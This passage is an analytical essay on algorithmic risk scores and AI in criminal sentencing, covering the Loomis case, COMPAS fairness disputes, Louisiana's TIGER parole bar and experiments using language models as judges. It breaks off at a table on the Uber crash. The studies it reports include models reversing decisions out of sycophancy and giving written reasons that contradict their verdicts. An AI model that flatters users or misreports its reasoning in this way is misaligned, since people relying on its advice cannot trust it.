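Courts may not use a risk score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe.

These rules are hard to separate. A judge who diverts a low-risk offender from prison has used the score to help decide whether that person goes to prison. The best way to reconcile the rules is to let a score count only toward keeping someone out of prison. But this limit makes little difference to an imprisoned offender who would have received probation with a lower score.

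Loomis's main complaint was that he couldn't challenge a secret formula. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his past (12 earlier arrests, for example), and could have corrected any mistakes. Checking the answers would reveal a typing error, but not whether the formula gives any answer too much weight. A defendant who thinks that COMPAS overweights arrests that never led to a conviction has no way to find out.

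He also objected that the score described a group and not him. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even without ever having committed a violent offence. His third objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this makes the predictions more accurate for both men and women.

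Reports that contain a score must now warn judges in writing that, among other things, the tool's weights are secret, some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that the rule lets judges consider COMPAS but not rely on it.

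The distinction between considering a risk score and relying on it is hard to maintain. Considering a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, the judge has relied on it. The court accepted the sentencing judge's assurance that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but he gave that assurance afterward, and nobody could test it.

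Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The lawyers for both sides could explain little about how it works, and her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. She also cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. If that finding holds generally, COMPAS's secret method gives courts little extra accuracy.

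### The dispute over race

Shortly before the Loomis decision, ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. The county used the scores mainly for bail. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would be arrested again.

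| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Not arrested again, but rated medium or high (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but rated low (miss rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated medium or high, and arrested again (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

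The second and third rows contain the evidence for ProPublica's case. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score, and white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than black ones to have had a low score.

Northpointe answered with a different definition of fairness, under which a score is fair if it means the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The last row supports the company. Among defendants rated medium or high, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again, so the rating meant about the same risk for both. Northpointe's 2009 study had also found that the score ranked defendants about equally well within each race. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score 67 per cent of the time when both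 were black and 69 per cent when both were white.

### Why both sides can be right

Both sets of figures are correct, as simple arithmetic can show. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rate, the share of people who are arrested again. In each group, 60 per cent of the people the tool flags are arrested again, and it fails to flag 40 per cent of those who are arrested again.

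| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (a miss rate of 0.4) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged (a precision of 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

In general,

*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* × (1 − *m*)

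where *f* is the false positive rate, *b* the base rate, *p* the precision and *m* the miss rate. If *p* and *m* are the same for two groups and *b* is not, *f* has to differ. The exceptions are of little practical use, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by making the miss rates or the precision unequal. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 74 per cent of the people in group A who are arrested again, compared with 40 per cent in group B. If it kept the miss rate at 40 per cent, its precision in group A would have to rise to 78 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in group B. Flagged people in the two groups would then have different chances of being arrested again, which violates Northpointe's definition.

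The Broward figures fit this pattern only partly, because the miss rates were unequal too. If the miss rate for white defendants had been 28 per cent, with their precision and base rate unchanged, the formula would give a false positive rate of 32 per cent. The gap between 45 and 32 therefore comes almost entirely from the base rates. The rest of the gap, from 32 down to 23, exists because COMPAS flagged a smaller share of the white defendants who went on to be arrested. This usually happens when one cut-off applies to two groups with different base rates. More people in the higher-rate group score above the cut-off, so the tool misses fewer of them and wrongly flags more.

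A difference in false positive rates does not by itself prove unfair treatment. Suppose the police also arrest 500 people from group B for trivial offences, the tool rates them all low, and none of them is arrested again. Group B's false positive rate falls from 17 to 10 per cent, although everyone else's score is unchanged.

Equal precision is a weaker defence than it looks, however, because it treats arrests as an accurate measure of offending. The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent may partly reflect where the police patrol, and it is impossible to tell how much from the same records. Northpointe's answer addresses the charge that COMPAS misreads the records, but if the records exaggerate how much more often black defendants offend, a tool can predict arrests perfectly and still be unfair.

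### Scores against people

A score with known errors might still be better than a judge's intuition. Researchers usually measure a tool by the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of six bail tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73, and larger studies of sentencing tools found 0.57 to 0.75. These tools do better than chance, but not by much.

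Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and the participants did about as well as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design helped the participants, because they learned after each answer whether it was right. In later experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse. Dressel and Farid's participants also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge reads police reports and victims' statements and watches the defendant in court. The experiment raises doubts about COMPAS, which has 137 variables, but it doesn't show how well judges decide bail, sentencing or parole.

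Comparing a tool with real judges is difficult because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem for bail by using cases that had been assigned by chance to judges who varied in leniency. Lenient judges released some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and those defendants' later conduct showed what jailing them would have prevented. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done. Bail also made the comparison fairer because the law required these judges to consider only risk, whereas a sentencing judge also has other aims.

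The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor. In simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their usual policy every time, while they were distracted by details that varied from case to case.

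These gains came from a machine-learning algorithm built for research, not from a tool that courts use. Later evidence on bail is less favourable to automation:

- Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes. Using an algorithm in the cases where they did so improved results, but the benefit of replacing every decision depended on how one values jail against crime.
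- Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA wrongly predicted reoffending more often than judges did, and that its recommendations on cash bail were needlessly harsh.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool that picks out low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly. This assumes that the people sent to prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, but they may have been more dangerous in ways only the judge could see. None of the seven direct comparisons in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's survey tested a parole board. The comparisons also do not show what judges do when they receive a score and can ignore it.

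### Whether risk can justify punishment

Even a perfect forecast of reoffending wouldn't determine how long somebody should spend in prison. Retributivists hold that a punishment should fit what the offender did and how much they were to blame. Suppose two men play equal parts in a burglary. One has a risk score of 2, and the other has a 9 because he is younger, has no job and spends time with people who have criminal records. A retributivist would say they deserve the same sentence, and that any extra years for the second man would punish him for a crime he hasn't committed.

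On the preventive view, punishment is a harm that only its good effects can justify. On this view, ignoring risk is unjust because it keeps harmless people in prison and releases dangerous ones. Ignoring risk can also make people more dangerous. The Wisconsin judgment cites the American Bar Association's warning that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if placed with higher-risk ones.

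Of the Broward defendants whom COMPAS flagged as at risk of violence, only about 20 per cent were arrested for a violent crime within two years. A court that imprisoned everyone flagged, in order to prevent those crimes, would have held about five people for each one who would otherwise have been arrested for a violent crime. Anyone who justifies punishment as prevention has to decide whether that is acceptable.

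The two views conflict most sharply over young offenders. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, on the grounds that young people have less self-control. But ProPublica found that, after adjusting for criminal history and other factors, Broward defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 6.4 times as likely to get one for violence. A judge who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it is due to age, and may give a longer sentence because the offender is young, when she would otherwise have treated youth as a reason for leniency.

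Many lawyers favour a compromise in which what an offender deserves sets the limits of a sentence and risk influences the choice within them. The Wisconsin court called risk scores "a poor fit" for deciding a sentence's length and severity. It quoted the scholars John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, who write that nobody should serve more time than they morally deserve because of a forecast. Indiana's supreme court lets scores affect how an offender serves a sentence but not its total length.

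This offers more protection when the limits are narrow. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 and a half years. If any sentence up to that maximum counted as deserved, risk could determine almost the whole sentence. The compromise is more convincing where courts use scores only to reduce sentences, which is how Virginia's tool was meant to be used. The high-scoring burglar would then serve no longer than he deserved, though still longer than his friend.

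Bail is easier to reconcile with risk scores, since the defendant has not been convicted and so deserves no punishment yet. A score is at least relevant to the question a bail judge must answer, although jailing a person who may be innocent needs a strong justification. Parole falls in between, because the court has already fixed the sentence and a retributivist can accept that risk decides how much of it the prisoner serves outside prison.

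### Louisiana's automatic bar

In Louisiana, a risk score can keep a prisoner from having a parole hearing. A law passed in 2024 abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August that year. Most people already in prison can still apply for parole, but only if a scoring system called TIGER rates them low-risk. In April 2025, ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom, reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating. Not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Seven experts the newsrooms consulted said no other state automatically excludes prisoners this way.

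Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) helped to develop TIGER for a different purpose. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk more counselling, therapy and job training. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that the tool draws on 15 years of data about more than 100,000 released prisoners and is at least 80 per cent accurate, compared with 62 per cent for the 13-question form it replaced. Even if that figure is right, up to one prediction in five is wrong. When TIGER only assigned services, someone wrongly rated "moderate" took a course they didn't need. Now the same mistake can mean years in prison, so a cut-off that was reasonable for assigning services may be much too low.

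Most of the inputs are facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. Efforts to reform in prison don't count. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, officials told him that his moderate rating made him ineligible. In 2021, when the parole board could still use its own judgement, it unanimously released Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record. Nearly four years after his release, Allen had not violated his parole. One success doesn't show that the board was usually right, but it illustrates the kind of evidence that the new rule excludes. A prisoner's current age and near-blindness are relevant even if the only aim is to prevent crime.

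The senator who sponsored the law, Patrick McMath, said that it would clear a backlog and let the board concentrate on the most deserving prisoners. But the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. Consistency would be a better argument, since the bail judges Kleinberg and colleagues studied treated similar risks erratically, but that argument would be stronger if the inputs were fair. Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied Virginia, told the reporters that black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate but that the police arrest black people more often. A score that counts drug convictions therefore includes that difference in arrests.

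Parole releases have since fallen sharply, though not only because of TIGER. In a later analysis, ProPublica counted 185 releases in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the old approval rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so fewer hearings explain roughly three-quarters of the drop. The law also requires three years of clean conduct instead of one, which keeps other prisoners from applying. The board's director says many prisoners with easier cases had already been released under reforms passed in 2017. The rest of the drop reflects a lower approval rate. Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members, and a new rule requires every vote to be unanimous.

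The law may also be unconstitutional. The United States Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after the offender has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that Louisiana appears to have done this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence and good behaviour cannot lower a TIGER score.

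## Machines that propose or decide a sentence

A risk score is one of several things a judge considers when choosing a sentence. Some programs go further and propose the sentence itself, such as three years in prison, which the judge can adopt or reject. In experiments, language models have also decided cases without a judge. Developers can build such programs to predict what a judge would impose or to work out what a judge ought to impose. Past cases are good evidence of what a judge would impose, but they are a good guide to what a judge ought to impose only if the past sentences were just.

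### Predicting what a judge would do

In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on Chinese criminal cases. In one example, a man named Deng cheated somebody out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. National law sets a sentence of three to ten years for fraud involving a "huge" amount, and guidelines in Hunan province count 50,000 yuan as huge. Deng had confessed and repaid the victim, who forgave him, so the judge imposed the minimum of three years.

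To predict such a sentence, the model reads the facts, lists the relevant factors, searches statutes, local guidelines, legal books and more than 10 million earlier judgments, and then gives a prison term. During reinforcement learning, 80 per cent of its reward depends on whether that term falls in the same band as the judge's sentence (there are ten bands, such as six to nine months), and 20 per cent depends on how a second language model rates the factors it listed.

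The system chose the right band in 46 per cent of cases from one collection and 44 per cent from another. A much simpler program that looks only at which words appear scored 42 and 33 per cent. Near misses count as failures, so these figures understate how close the predictions came. But the researchers had also removed harder cases, such as those with several charges. Chen and colleagues say that programs that predict the charge and the relevant law already help judges, but that no existing method predicts sentences satisfactorily.

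Even a perfect score would show only that the model can imitate judges. During training, the judge's sentence is the correct answer by definition. If Deng's judge had been too harsh, the model would have lost reward for proposing a fairer sentence.

A model that imitates judges also preserves their unequal treatment of defendants. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that Chinese courts tend to punish people with rural household registration more severely than people with urban registration. If judges give urban defendants 12 months and rural defendants 15 for the same theft, a model that minimises its errors will learn to predict the same three-month difference.

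Deleting household registration from the data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 90 per cent of farm workers have rural registration, compared with 20 per cent of other defendants, and the model can still see a defendant's occupation. Its best predictions are then:

- farm workers: 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 12 = 14.7 months
- everyone else: 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 12 = 12.6 months

The gap shrinks from three months to 2.1, and farm workers with urban registration now get longer sentences too. The developers could also delete occupation, but it is sometimes legally relevant, for example when an official takes bribes.

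Prediction does remove some disparities. If one judge gives 15 months and another gives 12 in similar cases because of their temperaments, and the model's inputs don't identify the judge, it will predict about 13.5 months whoever presides. A model trained on past sentences therefore tends to average out differences between judges while keeping differences between defendants that it can detect, directly or through a proxy.

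### Sentencing software in Malaysia and China

In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using software that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. A company owned by the Sarawak government built it using cases decided between 2014 and 2019. The company removed race from the inputs, which is sensible but may not be enough, for the same reason as in the farm workers example.

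The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, examined early cases and found that judges had followed the software's recommendation in about a third of them. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating facts, and others gave heavier ones because they wanted a stronger deterrent. This suggests that the judges were still thinking for themselves. But if they rejected most of the recommendations, the software can't have done much to make sentences more consistent, which was one of its purposes. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer whose client was among the first people sentenced with it, called its use unconstitutional and objected that Malaysia's criminal procedure code doesn't provide for the use of AI.

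Chinese courts have tried to reach similar judgments in similar cases on a much larger scale. In several places, software finds similar past cases and warns the judge if a draft sentence is far from the usual range. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult such a system in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. That December the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines under which AI may only assist judges, its output is only for reference, and judges can stop using it at any time.

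Requiring judges to explain departures from the software's average makes it easier for them to agree with it. When a judge moves a sentence towards the average, that sentence enters the records used to calculate the next average, so an unjustly harsh average could become harder to change over time. There is little independent evidence of how often Chinese judges follow the software or whether sentences have become more equal.

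### Language models compared with judges

Sentencing software for a few offences needs its own data and design, but a general-purpose language model can read any case file and write a judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

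Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the human judges. Rewording the instructions did little to make the model act more like a human judge.

*Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case involved a passenger who was hurt in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might select the law of the state where the accident happened, whereas a standard might select the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which takes more judgement. GPT-5 reached the legally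 correct answer every time, while the judges made mistakes even when they had a rule to apply.

The experiments don't establish that GPT-5 is the better judge. Posner and Saran point out that students in the first experiment had been as formalistic as GPT-4o, and few people would want students on the bench. Legal philosophers have long disputed whether a judge should ever let sympathy override precedent, and better software won't resolve that. The experiments also tested legal questions, not sentencing. A defendant's hard life can properly affect a sentence, even though it has no bearing on a question such as which state's law governs a car accident.

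*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The paper therefore suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

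The finding about variation is useful, but the finding about accuracy depends on the judges' average sentence being right. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. They differ from their 6-year average by a mean of 2.4 years, while a model that always outputs 7 years differs from it by only 1. But if the just sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of 2.8.

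### Changing facts that should not matter

A model's sentences can vary little on two cases and still depend on facts it should ignore. For *LLMs on Trial*, Hu and colleagues produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese judgments by changing one detail at a time. The 65 kinds of detail included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers excluded cases where a detail was legally relevant. They then asked 16 language models for a sentence.

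Changing a detail altered the sentence for more than 15 per cent of the documents on average, with the models' randomness at its lowest setting. Some of these changes were noise, since a model can give different answers to identical text even at that setting. Hu and colleagues therefore checked which details made sentences consistently longer or consistently shorter. They made 96 comparisons per model, so chance alone would make about five look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Of the 15 models tested at the lowest randomness setting, 14 had more significant results than chance was likely to produce. The defendant's wealth, for example, made a significant difference in 10 of 13 models.

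Many of the biases matched those that those researchers have found in real courts. When sex or household registration affected sentences, women usually got shorter ones and rural defendants usually got longer ones. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased, as one would expect if they had learned from the courts. But the models were also biased on details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, so court records can't be the only source of bias.

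These models were also poor at sentencing. They missed the real sentence by an average of 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219 per cent. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and didn't reason at length before answering. Larger and newer models in the sample were no fairer, but that doesn't show how today's best models would do.

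*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models with published results for people. One test looked for the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been a victim. The others looked for the halo effect, in which prestige influences unrelated judgements.

| What changed in the story | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
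|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | The student seems 0.5 points more moral (9-point scale) | 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The company sued for discrimination is prestigious | It pays 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months longer in prison | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | A death sentence is 1.5 points more likely (10-point scale) | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

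The halo effects were mostly weaker than in people, and the victim effect was as strong or stronger. Liu also reports that the models did not penalise a victim of sexual assault for having consented to intimacy earlier, as people tend to. The evidence for this is weak because only two models rated both versions of the story, and both gave the victim the maximum score each time, leaving no room for a higher rating in either.

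Each story ran only about ten times per model, so small differences mean little. The variation between runs is more worrying. Ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, and one model's awards against a company ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

### How far a good advocate can sway a model

Judges also hear arguments, and should be open to them without simply siding with the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 AI judges, each a language model with particular settings, on 15 appeals that had divided real judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, three of which also served as judges, wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. In each trial, the judge read one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and picked a winner.

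The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge who ignored their skill would let each win about half the time. For two advocates who meet in *n* trials,

persuadability = |wins of the first − wins of the second| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, persuadability is 0.25. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the same advocate always wins. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of trials on average across all pairs, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent.

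A low score can mean that a model judges independently or that it can't tell good arguments from bad. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The result changed in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 per cent with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Tossing a coin would change it in 50 per cent. GPT-5 nano's decisions therefore seem to have been close to random, although it had looked like the hardest judge to persuade.

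A good advocate may help a judge by raising a point the judge would have missed. Advocates did slightly better after seeing a summary of the arguments from the real case, so legal content had some effect. Human judges respond to skilled lawyers too, and the experiment doesn't show whether they do so more or less than the models. The order of the parties is not a legal argument, but even the largest commercial models changed their decision in 11 to 18 per cent of trials when only that order changed.

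Another test suggests that a judge who used such a model as an adviser and questioned its recommendation might well get a different one, whether or not her objection was sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5, allowed to reason at length, first decided each case without hearing any argument. An argument for the other side then led it to the opposite decision 11 per cent of the time when presented in a fresh conversation, and 55 per cent of the time when presented as a reply to its own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

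### What counts as reasonable

Many legal decisions depend on what is reasonable, and courts often leave that to a jury. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models 25 questions about reasonable amounts. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and the rest ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers, but some median answers were far apart.

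| What is a reasonable ... | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| police traffic stop? | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| wait for a criminal trial? | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| detention of an immigrant before removal? | 10 days | 90 days |
| share of a car maker's profits to spend on extra safety features? | 15% | 5% |
| ban on working for a former employer's competitors? | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards the government and perhaps towards companies. They also find that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

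The gap on detention may also exist because the models were recalling a statute. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove somebody after a final removal order. Most of the models also said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, which is a common legal minimum. Recalling the law is useful in a legal assistant, but it defeats the purpose of a juror, because courts ask juries about reasonableness partly to learn what ordinary people think, including when they disagree.

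GPT-5 applied the law perfectly to a car accident, but other models changed a sentence because the defendant was rich or poor. Differences between the models explain some of this contrast, and differences between the tasks may also contribute. The law determined the answer to the accident question, but in a fraud case like Deng's it allows any sentence from three to ten years. Irrelevant facts may influence models only where the law leaves a choice. No experiment has tested this directly, but if it is true, success on formal questions is weak evidence about sentencing, which mostly means choosing within a range.

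Consistency is similarly ambiguous. A model may produce nearly the same sentence each time it is given the same file, but a different one if a clerk puts the defence's argument first.

### The case for machine sentencing

The best reason to consider machines is that human judges differ so much. If the retired judges' sentences varied widely for the same offender, an offender's time in prison depends partly on which judge is available. Irrelevant events may matter as well. Liu cites an experiment in which rolling rigged dice influenced sentences, and a study of Israeli parole boards, which granted about 65 per cent of requests after a food break and almost none just before the next one. Critics have replied that the cases did not come up in random order, so hunger may explain much less of the pattern than it seems to. However, the evidence that judges differ doesn't depend on the parole study.

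A single program would apply the same approach in every courtroom, so it would also make the same mistakes everywhere. One harsh judge affects only her own cases. But if somebody found a mistake in the program, developers could correct it once for everyone.

Mistakes such as bias are easier to find in a model than in a judge. Hu and colleagues could show a model the same case with a rich defendant and then a poor one, but a sitting judge would notice the repetition. Their study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that models are more biased than judges. We know so much about models' biases partly because they are easy to test for. A court that wanted to use a model could require such tests first and repeat them after every update.

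Most of the work in a contested criminal case is establishing what happened, which limits how much time sentencing software could save. A model can propose a sentence in seconds, but software that only chose the sentence would not reduce the time spent on witnesses, evidence and adjournments. This weakens the argument for using it to clear backlogs such as India's, where more than 56 million cases are pending.

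### Circumstances, mercy and reasons

A common objection is that a program can't do justice to an individual. The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, whose article Jotwell reviews, distinguish "codified" justice, which applies a standard procedure to a set of facts, from "equitable" justice, in which a judge uses discretion in an individual proceeding. Suppose two people steal the same amount from an employer. One spends it on gambling, while the other pays for a parent's operation and has begun to repay the money. A program that considers only the offence, the amount and previous convictions would treat them alike.

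This objection is stronger against older software than against language models, which can take a description of the operation as input. It is still hard to decide how much weight the operation should get. A model trained on past sentences will use whatever weight judges gave to similar facts, and for a very unusual fact there may be nothing similar. The model may also give weight to the parent's neighbourhood. The more facts a model or a judge is free to consider, the more irrelevant facts can influence the sentence.

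Mercy is harder for a sentencing program to accommodate. A merciful judge, out of compassion, imposes a lighter sentence than the offender deserves, although the offender has no right to leniency. If a program reduced sentences whenever certain conditions held, everyone who met those conditions could demand the reduction, and the program would be applying an ordinary rule of mitigation. Granting reductions at random would avoid this problem, but the reductions would be arbitrary.

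A defender of machines can answer that human mercy is unfair too. Judges may feel more compassion for people who resemble their own children, so it would be better to write good grounds for leniency into the law, where everyone can claim them. This argument is right about the grounds legislators can foresee. For other grounds, a court could let the judge go below the program's sentence but not above it. Some inequality would return, but only as leniency, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. This would work badly if the program's sentences were as harsh as many of those in *LLMs on Trial*, because judges would have to keep reducing them.

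The objection about reasons is more serious. Courts give reasons so that the offender can understand the sentence and appeal if the reasoning is bad. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a program that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would reach them through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not through the reasons that justify them. Language models write out reasons, but these may not be what produced their decisions. Suttle and Lillis noticed that models occasionally reasoned in favour of one party and then named the other as the winner.

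Judges also rationalise. The judge in the Loomis case said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score, and nobody could check. With a model, an appeal court could rerun the case without the fact that supposedly mattered and see whether the sentence changed. It could also change the defendant's wealth, which might affect the sentence but is unlikely to appear in any explanation. So a model's written reasons deserve less trust than a judge's, but its behaviour is easier to test. These tests would protect a defendant only if the defence could run them on the version of the model that the court had used. Separately, some philosophers hold that a person is owed a human judge however well the machine performs.

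### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if courts use it to help them research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. That covers a program that recommends sentences but not one that only transcribes hearings. Developers of high-risk systems will have to control the quality of their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts.

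The Act's preamble states that final decisions in court must remain a human activity. A preamble doesn't create a binding rule by itself, and no article of the Act forbids a program from proposing a sentence. Since February 2025 the Act has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Tools that also use objective facts about past offences may fall outside the ban.

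India's Supreme Court has proposed stricter limits in its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts*. The court published the draft for consultation on 3 June 2026, and the blogger rawveg (2026) quotes from it in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*. The draft would forbid using AI to decide cases, impose sentences, produce risk scores for reoffending or bail, or assess witnesses' credibility, and no authority could relax these bans. Courts could still use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, checking documents and legal research.

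Under such rules, an Indian court could not use a tool like COMPAS, while a European court could use one that met the Act's requirements. The Indian ban would be simpler to enforce, but it would also exclude a tool that had proved fairer than judges. It also isn't completely clear what the ban would cover. A program that lists the sentences from the 50 most similar cases is a legal research tool, but a judge can see the average from that list as easily as if the program had recommended it.

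## Whether human supervision keeps judgement in the decision

Most of the rules for these machines count on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The AI Act requires developers to design court software so that people can oversee it, Wisconsin tells judges to consider a risk score without relying on it, and American policy wants commanders to exercise judgement over their weapons. To correct a machine, a supervisor needs:

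- enough time to notice a mistake and act on it;
- information that the machine lacks or has misread;
- the skill to tell a mistake from a correct output that looks odd;
- the authority to overrule the machine;
- an incentive to disagree, or at least no penalty for it.

Laws and policies mostly grant the authority and leave the rest to employers, armies and courts.

Supervisors can fail by showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. They can also fail by overruling the machine when it was right. Suppose a machine is right in 80 cases out of 100. A supervisor who spots half of the 20 errors corrects 10 of them. If she also overrules one in eight of the correct outputs, she adds 10 new errors, and her work has achieved nothing. In general, supervision reduces the number of errors only if

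(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. With a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, *c* has to be more than four times *w*. At 95 per cent, it has to be more than 19 times *w*. Better machines therefore need more discerning supervisors.

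The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. An officer who can only block attacks may reject several lawful targets for every civilian she saves and still do more good than harm.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018 happened in Tempe, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

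| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
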